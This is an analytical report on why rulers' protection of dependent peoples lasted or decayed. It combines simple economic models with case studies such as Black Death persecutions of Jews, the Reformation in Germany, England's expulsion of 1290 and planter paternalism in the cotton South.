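# Why rulers' protection of dependent peoples lasted or decayed

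## What protective rule is and how its cases can be compared

Protective rule is rule over people who cannot remove their ruler, but whom the ruler keeps alive, provides for and guards against others. Kings, landlords, missionaries, colonial powers and the heads of hospitals have all practised it. Some of these arrangements lasted for centuries, while others ended within a few years in neglect, eviction or massacre. Historians and economists have mostly studied them one at a time and under other names, such as paternalism, patronage, trusteeship or serfdom. Comparing them could help explain what gives a power that nobody can remove a lasting reason to treat people well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI development, attributes much of the match between states' actions and their people's interests to the states' need for labour, taxes and soldiers.

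In this report, dependents are people, such as patients in a nineteenth-century asylum, whose safety and livelihood rest on a power they can neither remove nor control. The protector is that power, which may be one person, such as a Highland chief with tenants on his land, or an institution, such as the Jesuit order in its missions among the Guaraní of South America.

Protective rule can have any motive. A landowner who shields his workers from a mob practises it whether he acts from religious duty or because he needs them at harvest. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie 1993) describes a self-interested arrangement, an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service in exchange for goods they could not buy on a market. Alston and Ferrie call this paternalism and add that the word implies no value judgment.

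Good treatment means survival, material provision and safety from violence. A Qing official who opened a granary in a famine year treated villagers well in this sense, though they had no say in his appointment. Decay is a lasting fall in good treatment through neglect, exploitation, expulsion or killing. It includes a landlord's eviction of his tenants to make room for sheep, but not one hungry winter that lord and tenant both suffer.

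### Why freedom needs a separate score

This definition of good treatment leaves out freedom on purpose. A protector may feed people well but forbid them to leave, and a single score for how well they lived would not show both facts.

Philosophers in the republican tradition understand liberty as independence from anyone's arbitrary power, and they use two imagined cases to distinguish it from the absence of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to avoid trouble by reading his master's moods would become freer. Many people find that conclusion absurd because the master may still whip the slave tomorrow, even if the slave is better off for his skill. In the other case, a lightly governed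 colony wins independence from an empire, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Interference has risen, yet few would say that the people have lost political liberty. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, attributes the idea behind these cases to Roman writers, who held that a slave lacked freedom however much latitude the master allowed.

Critics of this view, going back to William Paley in 1785, have held that "independence from arbitrary power" is an obscure name for being secure against interference. If so, a reliably kind master would give his slaves most of what matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit replies that someone with an exceptionally kind master still has a master.

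A historical comparison can leave that dispute open and score provision and freedom separately. The two can move in opposite directions. If a ruler raises the grain ration and closes the border in the same year, an average would show neither change. Avoiding circularity seems to me the stronger reason for separate scores. The chance to leave is one of the suspected causes of good treatment, so if the freedom to leave also counted as part of good treatment, every case with an open border would confirm the theory by definition.

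### Why a protector's promise is weak

Suppose a lord has empty fields, so he promises land and grain to families who will settle on his estate and work it. The families give up their homes elsewhere, come and clear the ground. Some years later the price of wool rises, and the lord would earn more by breaking his promise and using the land for sheep. The families cannot dismiss him, and any court near enough to hear them is under his authority, so nothing forces him to keep his word. Even if he meant the promise when he made it, families with foresight would have had reason to doubt it.

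Economists call this a commitment problem. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why it is worse in politics than in trade. The Coase theorem holds that people who can write enforceable contracts at no cost will bargain their way to the outcome with the largest total gain, regardless of who owns what at the start. If that held between rulers and subjects, a ruler would never ruin productive people, since both sides could do better by sharing what the subjects produce. But the state enforces most contracts, and no outside agency can enforce a contract against the state. The subjects also can't buy the ruler out with a promise of payment, because once he has given up power, he can't make them pay.

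Reputation can partly fill the gap, because ruler and subjects deal with each other year after year. A simplified version of the reasoning fits in one line. Let v be the protector's yearly gain from the dependents after the cost of their care, let G be what he could get by breaking the promise once and ending the relation, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he puts on next year compared with this one. He keeps the promise as long as

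v / (1 − δ) ≥ G.

In an invented example, the dependents' work brings in 10 a year, their care costs 6, and seizing everything they have would bring in 30. With δ at 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 4 / 0.1, or 40, so the protector keeps it. Two changes could each make him break it, even if the dependents did nothing differently. If a machine cut the value of their work from 10 to 8, keeping the promise would be worth only 20. It would also be worth 20 if the work kept its value but a threatened coup made him doubt his future, so that δ dropped to 0.8.

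Prosperity can also endanger such agreements. In Acemoglu's model, once current output passes some point, the ruler would rather seize all of it than keep the agreement.

A ruler can also make his promises believable by giving someone the means to bring him down. In Myerson's model, leaders compete for power and must recruit supporters. A leader whom no third party can judge attracts only limited support, because his followers expect him to deny later what he owes them. He does better if he organises them into a court that could cause his downfall. This protects the supporters, but dependents by definition have no such power over their protector. Unless some of his supporters take up their cause, something else has to keep them safe.

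### Six mechanisms

Six mechanisms might supply what the bare promise lacks. Each makes its own demands on the dependents, on the protector and on third parties.

- Usefulness gives the protector a selfish reason for care, because people who have starved or fled yield no work, taxes or soldiers. The dependents must supply something he cannot get more cheaply elsewhere, and he must look far enough ahead to value next year's yield. Third parties need only refrain from offering him a substitute.
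- Competition between rulers improves treatment when several of them want the same people. It fails if the rivals agree to return each other's runaways, or if the dependents have nothing that a rival wants. The protector must also stand to lose by losing them.
- The chance to leave obliges a protector who wants to keep his people to match their outside option, the best life they could obtain elsewhere. They need the means to travel and some knowledge of where to go, he must be unable to stop them, and someone must let them in or leave land open to them.
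- Under outside oversight, a stronger power watches the protector and can penalise him. This asks for a channel through which dependents can complain and a protector with something to lose. The overseer needs good information, and a willingness to act that survives changes in its own interests.
- Legal standing is the recognised right to bring a claim before a court in one's own name. Dependents must be able to afford a case and to survive the protector's anger at it. Judges must be independent of him, and he must obey them or fear whoever enforces their rulings.
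- A binding belief, such as a religious duty or a code of honour, makes ill-treatment costly in the protector's own eyes. It asks little of the dependents beyond belonging to the group that the belief covers. The protector has to hold it sincerely and hand it on to his successors, and priests or peers who share it can shame him when he lapses.

The main cases, with the condition that changed in each, are these.

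| Dependents | Protector | Period | Condition that changed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in medieval cities | Emperors, princes, town councils | 11th–16th centuries | Plague; later, Christian competition in lending | Usefulness lowered the risk of persecution without removing it |
| Cotton workers in the US South | Landowners | 1865–1960s | Machines took over the harvest | The reason to protect went with the need for labour |
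| Highland clans | Chiefs, later as commercial landlords | 18th–19th centuries | Chiefs no longer needed fighting men; sheep paid better | Landlords evicted tenants |
| Gulf citizens | Ruling families | Since the mid-20th century | Oil revenue replaced local taxes | Provision rose although rulers needed citizens' work less |
| Asylum patients | States and asylum superintendents | 19th–20th centuries | Patient numbers outgrew staff and funds | Care worsened despite humane ideals |
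| Serfs | Lords | 14th–19th centuries | Plague made labour scarce | Freer in western Europe, more tightly bound in the east |
| Peoples of colonial mandates | Britain, France and other mandatory powers | 1920–1946 | The League of Nations began to supervise | Publicity, with little power to compel |
| Native American nations | US federal government | From the 1830s | The Supreme Court recognised some of their rights | A favourable ruling in 1832 did not stop removal |
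| Guaraní in the missions | Jesuits | 17th–18th centuries | Spain expelled the order | The missions declined under new administrators |
| Famine victims in Qing China | Emperors and officials | 18th–19th centuries | State finances weakened while the duty remained | Belief without means gave weaker relief |

These people were not all equally dependent. A Gulf citizen with a passport and savings has options that a Russian serf lacked, and a medieval Jewish community might pay several protectors and play them against each other. The Gulf states also don't fit a simple rule that protection depends on how useful people are to their rulers. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as an example of governments that grow more independent of their citizens, yet the Gulf rulers kept providing for theirs.

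### Limits of the comparison

Famous collapses take up too large a share of the evidence. Historians write books about clearances and massacres, but seldom about landlords who went on housing tenants they no longer needed. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how far such a selection can mislead. Scholars had noticed that a handful of fast-growing economies, among them Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the larger sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

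The same error is possible here. Even if every known collapse followed a fall in the dependents' usefulness, we would still need to know how often usefulness fell and protection continued. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the problem deserves attention even from scholars who do not care whether their findings generalise. The date at which a history ends also affects whether protection appears to have lasted. An account of the Highland clans would describe a durable bond between chief and clansman if it ended in 1740, but the failure of that bond if it ended in 1850.

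The best remedy is to count every place at risk, including those where no disaster came. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama 2017) does this for the Black Death. Its main sample is 124 western European cities with a Jewish community in 1347 and a known plague mortality rate. About half of the cities with a Jewish community persecuted it, so there are many on each side to compare. Few of the other cases in the table allow a similar comparison.

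Conditions also tend to change together. War can empty a treasury, topple a ruler and close a border within the same year, and any of the three could have caused a decay that follows. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) could separate two such causes because they had a long record of anti-Jewish violence in the western Russian Empire, from 1800 to 1927. Waves of pogroms came when crop failures coincided with political turmoil. The famine of 1891, the empire's largest in the period, struck during political stability and set off no wave. In a record of only the violent years, hunger and turmoil would always have appeared together. Grosfeld and her colleagues acknowledge that the study still has a gap. Nothing random determined where Jews worked as lenders and grain traders, so the researchers had to check by other means that local hatred had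 not shaped both occupation and violence.

Protectors kept most of the records, in estate books, mission reports and official returns, and had reasons to make their care look generous and their motives pure. Counts of deaths, runaways and rations are usually safer evidence than a protector's account of his own intentions, though he may have distorted the counts too. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, points out that later historians' accounts of the same period differ in substance and in the theories built into them, and that social scientists pay almost no attention to how they choose among these accounts. Researchers who take each case from the historian whose account best fits their thesis will find the thesis confirmed.

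One case in which a single condition changed is more informative than many similar cases in which several changed together. Suppose that in ten cases usefulness, belief and outside oversight all weakened before the decay. All three explanations fit these cases equally well, and an eleventh such case would not help to choose between them. A case in which usefulness fell while belief and oversight held would help. If good treatment survived, usefulness was not necessary in that case, and if it collapsed, belief and oversight were not enough to sustain it.

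The Reformation in Germany offers a fairly clean break for comparing cases. The Catholic ban on usury had given Jews an advantage in moneylending, and after 1517 they lost it in the regions that became Protestant. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, compared the change in persecution in Protestant areas with the change in Catholic ones, using data they collected for more than 1,000 cities. This comparison removes the effect of any war or bad harvest that struck both regions equally. Persecution became more common in the Protestant areas relative to the Catholic ones.

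The Reformation changed beliefs as well as lending, and Martin Luther wrote violently against the Jews, so religious hostility could also explain the shift. Becker and Pascali partly answer this objection by finding that the shift was stronger in cities where Jews had already established themselves as moneylenders. New Christian competitors would matter most in those cities, whereas hostile preaching alone would have no obvious reason to do more harm there.

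## How economic usefulness gives a ruler reason to protect

A ruler has a selfish reason to look after useful people only up to the point where further care would cost him more than it brings in. A small invented model illustrates where that point lies.

### How much care a dependent's work pays for

Suppose a protector spends c on a dependent's food, shelter and defence. The chance that the dependent survives and stays is

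q(c) = 1 − e^(−c/k).

The chance starts at zero and climbs towards certainty as spending grows, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The number k measures how costly care is. Spending an amount equal to k buys a chance of about 63 per cent, so a high k stands for dear grain, a hard climate or dangerous neighbours. A dependent who survives and stays yields V, and the protector chooses c to make

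q(c)V − c

as large as possible. One more coin of care raises the expected yield by (V/k)e^(−c/k) coins. He goes on spending until that figure has fallen to one, which gives

c* = k ln(V/k)

as long as V is greater than k. If V is at most k, he spends nothing.

If k is 10, a dependent who yields 100 receives care worth about 23, and one who yields 20 receives about 7. A dependent who yields 10 or less receives nothing, even though the yield is still worth having, because care secures only a chance of it. If the yield V is 8, for example, the first coin spent on care returns only about 0.8 of a coin, so a selfish protector never spends it.

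V is the value of one more person, which can be far below the value of the group. A lord may need labourers to bring in the harvest and still let one of them starve, because another is available to replace him.

The protector may also feel goodwill toward the dependent. If he values its survival for its own sake at a, in the same units as V, he acts as if the dependent yielded V + a, and spends k ln((V + a)/k) whenever V + a is greater than k. If the dependent yields nothing, he protects it only if a alone is greater than k. These are the results with k still at 10.

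| Yield V | Goodwill a | Care | Chance of surviving and staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 23 | 90% |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 33% |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 20 | 7 | 50% |

(A chance of zero is a simplification, since people whom nobody helps can often feed themselves.)

Mild goodwill of 5 makes a large difference to a dependent who yields 10. It makes none to one who yields nothing, and would barely matter to one who yields 100, whom the protector looks after anyway. The cost of care also matters a good deal. If k fell from 10 to 1, the same goodwill would give a dependent who yields nothing an 80 per cent chance, at a cost of about 1.6. A protector who lets unproductive people die when grain is expensive might keep them alive when it is cheap, with no more goodwill than before.

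Hatred counts as negative goodwill. When it outweighs the dependents' economic value, so that V + a is below zero, the protector would rather have them gone and may expel or kill them instead of just neglecting them.

A protector can keep people with guards and fences, not only with care, so a high V is a motive for coercion as well as for kindness. The model leaves this out because it makes the flattering assumption that care is the only way to keep them.

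### A lasting stake in what people produce

Rulers mostly deal with whole populations, and they take from them as well as provide for them. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, observed that nobody had ever found a large society that obtained peaceful order through an agreement among its members, and he looked for the origin of order in the self-interest of the strong instead. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a formal argument about a bandit chief. While bandits roam, people have little reason to produce anything, so there is little to steal. A chief who can hold a territory is the only one robbing it, so he bears much of the loss when robbery discourages work. He therefore gains by taking less and providing order.

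An example with invented numbers shows why a ruler limits his taxes. Suppose his subjects would produce 100 if untaxed, but produce only 100(1 − t) at tax rate t. His revenue is then 100t(1 − t). He collects 9 at a rate of 90 per cent and 25 at 50 per cent, which is his maximum. At that rate he also gains from spending on a road or a garrison, as long as each coin he spends adds more than two coins to output, because he keeps half of what it adds. His subjects would want him to keep spending until the last coin added only one.

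In the care model too, a ruler spends more on care when he has a larger stake. A ruler who collects half of a dependent's yield of 100 has 50 to lose and spends about 16 on care. If he collects only a tenth, he has 10 to lose and spends nothing. McGuire and Olson call a large stake "encompassing" and extend the reasoning to democracies. A ruling majority that earns income in the market loses some of it when taxes discourage work, so it takes less for itself than an autocrat would.

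This argument about income explains why a ruler would protect his subjects as a whole, but a ruler with a stake in the output of his whole realm may still sacrifice a small group if doing so calms everyone else. He also needs to expect to stay in power long enough to collect the income. In Acemoglu's account of rulers and subjects, giving weight to the future is likewise what makes a promise worth keeping. Testing whether usefulness protects a hated minority requires cases where the minority's usefulness changed.

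### Plague and persecution, 1347–1352

The Black Death reached Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the population over the next few years. It gave towns both a motive to persecute Jews and a reason to protect them. Many Christians believed that Jews had caused the plague by poisoning wells, and the more people died, the more there was to blame them for. But trade and credit also collapsed, so a town that had lost much of its population had more need of Jews who could still lend money and trade. Jedwab and colleagues call these the scapegoating effect and the complementarities effect. In their framework, a town persecutes Jews when the scapegoating effect is the stronger of the two.

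The main sample covers 124 of the 363 towns in western Europe where Jews lived just before the Black Death. Between 1347 and 1352, 58 of the 124 persecuted their Jews. There were 53 pogroms and 13 expulsions, so some towns had both.

Towns with higher mortality were less likely to persecute. In the simplest estimate, the chance of a persecution starts at 0.83 and falls by 0.009 for each percentage point of mortality. A town with mortality 18.5 points higher than another's, a difference of one standard deviation, would be about 17 points less likely to persecute. In a more flexible estimate, the chance instead rises to about 0.8 at 16 per cent mortality, then falls to zero at 80 per cent. Mortality alone accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation in persecution between towns.

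The evidence suggests that the hard-hit towns were not simply more tolerant to begin with. Death rates were unpredictable (Venice lost 60 per cent of its people and Milan 15) and unrelated to a town's size or access to markets. The towns hit hardest had also persecuted no less than others in the generations before the plague. However, when Jedwab and colleagues controlled for 27 other characteristics of the towns, the estimated link between death rates and persecution shrank from 0.009 to 0.005 and was only marginally significant.

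They also used two instruments, which are variables that shift the suspected cause, here mortality, and affect the outcome only through it. The first was a town's trading access to Messina, holding constant its access to all other towns. The plague was deadlier in its early months, so towns with good connections to Messina suffered more, and Messina was otherwise not an especially important place. This instrument gave a fall of 0.016 for each point of mortality. The second was the number of months between October 1347 and the town's first infection, which gave a fall of 0.028. Both estimates have the same sign as the simple one and are larger.

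The date of infection is the weaker of the two instruments. In September 1348 Jews confessed under torture at the castle of Chillon, in what is now Switzerland, to poisoning wells, and the story spread from there. Towns that caught the plague later had more time to hear it. The date could therefore have affected persecution through rumour as well as through mortality, which may be why this estimate is so large. In their simpler regressions, Jedwab and colleagues allowed for the rumour by controlling for late infection and for distance from Chillon, from the Rhine and from the first towns that received warnings by letter. The protective effect was then between 0.005 and 0.007 for each point, which seems the safest reading of the evidence.

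Illness and loss of population probably don't explain why persecution was less likely in the worst-hit towns. A pogrom needed little organisation, and the plague stayed in a town for about five months on average. The estimate also remains at 0.009 without the quarter of towns that had the highest mortality, where exhaustion should have mattered most. A change of mind about who was guilty is also an unlikely explanation, because 42 of the 58 persecutions came after the pope rejected the accusation in September 1348.

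#### Did lending and trade protect?

If towns spared Jews because they needed them, mortality should have reduced persecution most where Jews did work that the town could not replace. Jedwab and colleagues found records of Jewish moneylending in 51 of the 124 towns. In those towns, each additional percentage point of mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the others. Mortality also had a stronger effect in the largest towns, those with the best access to markets, and those where two medieval trade routes crossed.

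The published estimates do not show that Jews were safer where they lent money. A separate term for lending towns raises the chance of persecution by 60 percentage points before mortality is taken into account. At average mortality, about 39 per cent, a lending town was still roughly 30 percentage points more likely to persecute than a town with no recorded lending. The danger fell faster in lending towns as deaths rose and the town's need grew, but the gap closed only when about three-quarters of the population had died.

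Debt is one plausible reason for the higher starting point, because killing a lender could cancel what people owed him. Farmers borrowed in spring and repaid around October, and mortality had little or no protective effect in towns where the plague arrived in those months. Differences in record-keeping may also explain it, because historians know more about large and well-documented communities and so are more likely to have found evidence that their members lent money and that they were massacred.

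The evidence on competition from Christian bankers is also weaker than it looks. In towns near Florence, Genoa, Venice and three other financial centres, higher mortality gave Jews no extra protection. Jedwab and colleagues take this to mean that Jews were easier to replace there. But their estimates imply that these towns hardly persecuted Jews at any level of mortality, so there was almost no persecution for higher mortality to reduce.

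#### The pull of blame

Hostility could cancel the protection. Higher mortality no longer lowered the risk to Jews in the towns nearest to Chillon or to the Rhine, along which the rumour travelled. The same was true near places where crusaders had massacred Jews in 1096, near the sites of thirteenth-century accusations of ritual murder, and in towns where Jews had arrived within the previous five years. The church calendar also seems to have mattered. Mortality protected Jews more than usual where the plague arrived in Lent, a season of penance, and not at all where it arrived around Easter, when preachers dwelt on the death of Christ. These findings are tentative because Jedwab and colleagues tested nearly forty such characteristics on 124 towns, and a few would look important by chance.

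Strasbourg's Jews were killed even though they were important to the town as merchants and lenders. The city council tried to protect them, arguing that nobody should die on hearsay, but guild members saw them as competitors. When the council's opponents overthrew it, one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. The Jews' work was still valuable, but power had passed from people who gained from it to people who lost by it. In the care model, V is always the value to whoever decides.

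Towns that carried out pogroms against Jews during the plague probably harmed their own economies. They grew more slowly in later centuries than towns that had not, whereas towns that expelled their Jews showed no such loss, possibly because the exiles could return. Jedwab and colleagues warn that persecution was not random, so these comparisons may not be causal. If the pogroms did slow growth, this suggests that the prospect of future income was too weak to restrain a frightened town.

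Jedwab and colleagues cannot observe how much a council in 1348 valued its lenders, so they infer it from what towns did. They do not know how many Jews lived in most of the 124 towns. Some of the death rates are guesses from chronicles, in which they count "decimated" as 80 per cent. The sample also leaves out every place whose ruler had already expelled the Jews, including the whole of England. The plague raised the need for Jewish lenders within a few months, so the study does not show what happens when need falls and stays low for generations.

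### When others could do the same work

The Reformation in Germany reduced the need for Jewish lenders. They did nothing differently after 1517, but in Protestant cities their Christian neighbours could now lend at interest too. A protected group's value to the ruler (V) usually falls because other people become able to do its work, even though the work is still valuable.

Becker and Pascali recorded whether each of 1,298 German cities killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. Protestant cities became 5.2 percentage points more likely to do so after the Reformation, relative to Catholic ones. This is a substantial change, since the average over the whole period was 13 per cent. Persecution had long been declining across Germany and kept declining in Catholic cities, but in Protestant ones it rose during the sixteenth century before falling again.

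If lost usefulness caused the rise, the rise should have been steepest where credit mattered most. It was about four times as large in Protestant cities that had specialised in trade as in other Protestant cities. Compared with the corresponding change in Catholic cities, the extra effect in trading cities was 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on the definition of a trading city, and was statistically significant in three of four versions. The main result did not change when schools were added to the analysis. Protestants also built schools, and better-educated Christians might have competed with Jews in every skilled trade.

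Anti-Jewish writing shifted in the same direction. Becker and Pascali used a text classifier to identify anti-Jewish titles among more than 88,000 books printed in German cities between 1450 and 1600. After the Reformation, the share of such titles rose in Protestant cities, relative to Catholic ones, by about 0.3 percentage points, which is roughly equal to the average share of 0.3 per cent.

Luther's own hostility could also explain the stronger effect in cities with established Jewish lenders. He attacked Jewish moneylending in particular, and Becker and Pascali concede that some of his readers may have turned their anger on the cities where Jews lent. His pamphlets probably also reached the trading cities first. Religious hostility and economic competition may have worked together, since a Christian who wanted to enter moneylending had a new reason to listen when Luther said that Jews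 should leave it.

The economist Saumitra Jha has modeled when economic usefulness keeps the peace between a minority of outsiders and locals who are armed or more numerous. As Becker and Pascali describe his model, peace can last if the two groups supply different things, if the outsiders' advantage is hard for the locals to copy or seize, and if the outsiders can credibly threaten to leave. Skill and reputation, for example, are harder to seize than silver. The Catholic ban on usury kept Christians from competing as moneylenders for as long as they respected it.

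In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Jha compared Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other Indian towns. Muslims in the ports had connections across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours could not replicate, so each group gained from the other. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, although Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on overseas trade some two centuries before that.

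This result counts against the view that good treatment lasts only as long as usefulness does. Jha attributes the long peace to institutions that grew up around the trade and survived it. The German cities had also lived with Jewish lenders for centuries, but relations there worsened within a few generations. The Indian case is only loosely comparable to a ruler's protection of dependents, however, because riots are violence between neighbours and the Muslims of a port town were not simply the dependents of a protector. The ports may also have differed from inland towns in ways that no study can fully measure.

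In the model, the minority can also buy safety by paying the strongest locals, usually the rulers. This gives rulers a reason to let the poor attack the minority from time to time, because the minority will pay more when it is afraid.

### The king's Jews in England

Jews settled in England after the Norman conquest of 1066 under the direct protection of the king, who regarded them and their property as his. Royal courts enforced their loans and royal castles sheltered them from mobs. In return, the king taxed them whenever he liked and took a share of what they left when they died. In 1190 a mob in York, led by men who owed money to Jewish lenders, brought about the death of the city's Jews and burned the records of the debts. Soon afterwards the crown ordered lenders to deposit copies of their bonds in official chests. This protected the loans and let royal officials see how much each lender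 was owed, and therefore how much the king could take.

McGuire and Olson's reasoning suggests that the king would tax the Jews with restraint, because nobody else could tax them without his leave and he would bear the loss if he ruined them. Henry III ruined many of them anyway. In the 1240s and 1250s he levied taxes so heavy that lenders had to sell their loans cheaply to raise the money, and they never recovered their former wealth. He was short of cash, and the Jews could not refuse to pay, whereas his barons refused him general taxes for most of his reign. A king in that position puts little weight on future revenue, even if his monopoly on taxing them is secure.

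Henry III's son Edward I forbade Jews to lend at interest in 1275, and a few years later his courts hanged hundreds of them on charges of clipping coins. In July 1290 he ordered all the Jews of England, probably two or three thousand people, to leave by November.

Lost revenue, a common explanation for the king's expulsion of the Jews in 1290, only partly fits the order of events. Revenue from the Jews had already collapsed, and a king who still lived off their loans would have had a strong reason to keep them. But the collapse came about thirty years before the expulsion, which is a long delay between cause and effect. Low revenue also explains neglect better than expulsion. In the care model, a protector who gains little from people stops spending on them. He goes to the trouble of removing them only if he dislikes having them there or if somebody pays him to do it.

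In the summer of the expulsion, parliament granted Edward a tax that raised more than £100,000, far more than he could still have extracted from the Jews. Many of the knights who consented to it represented landowners who resented Jewish lending. On this view, the expulsion was part of a bargain, and Edward gave up little by agreeing to it because his revenue from the Jews had already fallen.

The bargain cannot fully explain the expulsion of 1290, because Edward had already expelled the Jews from Gascony, his duchy in south-western France, in 1287 without any such grant. This suggests that religious conviction or plain hostility also played a part. The accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood had begun in England in the twelfth century, and Becker and Pascali cite Menache (1985), who uses such libels and stereotypes to explain the English and French expulsions. But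 hostility was already old by 1290, and for two centuries English kings had found it worthwhile to resist it.

The kings also partly caused the fall in revenue. Henry had taxed away the lenders' capital and Edward had outlawed their main business, so one cannot treat the Jews' lost usefulness as an independent cause of the change in the crown's behavior. If Edward already wanted them gone or at least converted, the ban of 1275 was an early step toward that goal, and the low revenue of the 1280s was one of its results.

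Philip IV of France expelled the Jews in 1306, while they still had property worth seizing, and took it. His successor let them return in 1315 in exchange for payment. Their economic usefulness helps explain why they were allowed back, though it had not prevented the expulsion and may have provoked it. The English crown had taken nearly everything its Jews owned before it expelled them in 1290, and no English king invited them back for the rest of the Middle Ages.

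## What happened when dependents' work was no longer needed

Henry III and Edward I helped ruin the lenders whose money the English crown later did without. A better test would be a case in which the protectors did not themselves make their dependents less useful, and the cotton South comes fairly close. For most of a century after the Civil War, landowners looked after workers they needed for the harvest. Between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, machines replaced most of those workers.

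### The planters' bargain

Many cotton workers in the old plantation counties farmed as tenants or as sharecroppers, who gave the landowner part of the crop in return for the use of land. According to *The Economics of Paternalism* (Alston and Ferrie, 1999), a planter might give workers he thought loyal a house, fuel and a garden plot, lend them money, arrange medical care, and support families through a bad season and workers in old age. He might also speak to the sheriff or the judge when one of them was in trouble. This could matter more than all the other help to Black workers, whom the law barely protected. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome, 2020) cites a count of 247 lynchings between 1877 and 1950 in the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta, a flood plain of eighteen counties in north-western Mississippi.

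In return the planter got cheaper supervision. His tenants worked scattered plots, where an overseer could not easily watch them, and a family that left before the harvest was hard to replace. Suppose a worker would save himself effort worth 10 by skimping, and would lose something worth B if the planter caught him and turned him out. If p is the chance that the planter catches him, he works honestly as long as

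p × B ≥ 10.

If the house, credit and protection are together worth 50 more than a worker could find elsewhere, the planter needs to catch only one shirker in five. He has to catch one in two, and pay for more overseers, if a federal pension and an honest court cut that difference to 20.

Danger outside the plantation raises B, as a better house does, and planters helped sustain that danger. In a footnote to *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985), Alston and Ferrie remark that a discriminatory state surely made the planters' protection more valuable, and that planters were instrumental in maintaining that state.

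Landlords also made money directly from some of the benefits they provided. Fligstein's *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* reports that they depended on tenants' payments for seed, fertiliser and living expenses as well as on rent, and that for a long time this trade was more profitable than buying machines. Landlords gave families credit to buy food until the harvest, then took a share of the family's earnings.

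Nobody knows how many planters were generous. J. Morgan Kousser, who reviewed Alston and Ferrie's book for the Independent Institute, points out that the benefits may have been meager or may have reached only a small proportion of workers. He also asks whether many tenants stayed on one plantation long enough to receive support in old age.

### The fight over federal welfare

Direct records of paternalism are scarce, so Alston and Ferrie (1999), in *The Politics of Maintaining Paternalism*, looked for its traces in Congress. If planters valued their workers' dependence, they should have fought any public programme that offered what planters provided. They had the means to do so. Landowners and merchants in the plantation counties, according to Alston and Ferrie, controlled the Democratic party, which dominated southern politics. Southern members of Congress kept their seats for decades, and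 Congress gave committee chairs to those who had served longest.

The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from old-age and unemployment insurance. Alston and Ferrie attribute this to southern pressure, but the exclusion applied in every state, and Congress recorded no vote on it, so nobody can count its supporters. Racism alone is a poor explanation, because the exclusion hurt more white workers than Black workers.

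State programmes were simpler for southern politicians to control, since they could set the payments themselves. In 1934 southern states that paid Mothers' Aid, a benefit for mothers without a breadwinner, gave an average of $19.68 per recipient, compared with $25.82 elsewhere. Alston and Ferrie find this consistent with their account. But income per head in the South was barely half the national average in the late 1930s, so a benefit at three-quarters of the level elsewhere was not low by local standards. The average also leaves out mothers whom officials turned away.

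Southern politicians welcomed federal crop subsidies that local landowners administered, but turned against the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that lent money to poor tenants, set up cooperatives and pressed for better tenancy contracts. In 1943 they cut its most threatening programmes. They also backed the bracero programme more strongly than politicians from any other region. It brought Mexican farm workers into the country from 1942 to 1964, although Arkansas and Texas were the only southern states to receive many of them. Alston and Ferrie argue that southern politicians backed the programme because growers elsewhere who could hire Mexicans had less reason to draw workers away from southern plantations.

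Kousser replies that a wish for low wages explains the bracero votes just as well. He adds that California's farm corporations, which hired migrants and offered them no paternal care, fought federal labour rules just as hard. The timing also counts against the argument, because Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in steps in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most planters had a mechanical picker. The argument could be defended on the grounds that tractors and wage labour had already made tenants less important by then, but in that case the picker did not end the opposition.

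These objections weaken the claim that planters were defending paternalism in particular, but they weaken the broader point about usefulness less. Whether planters wanted loyal workers or merely cheap ones, they only had a reason to keep federal welfare out while they needed many workers.

In 1964, southern-dominated committees let through both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, the central law of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Ballantyne (2023), in *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s*, agrees with Alston and Ferrie that mechanisation had greatly reduced southern opposition by then, but some opposition remained. The Senate passed the Economic Opportunity Act by 61 votes to 34, and Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2024) reports that only one of the twelve Democrats who voted against it was a northerner. Ballantyne counts ten southerners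 among the supporters. Southern Democrats in the Senate therefore seem to have split about evenly rather than opposing the bill as a bloc.

### Did machines push workers out, or did factories draw them away?

Alston and Ferrie assume that planters stopped needing workers. But if workers left first, for better jobs, the planters did not drop them. Economists have disagreed about this for decades. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the fall in hand picking to higher factory pay and 21 per cent to cheaper machines. Donald Holley, who used a similar method on a shorter period, put the shares at 60 and 40 per cent.

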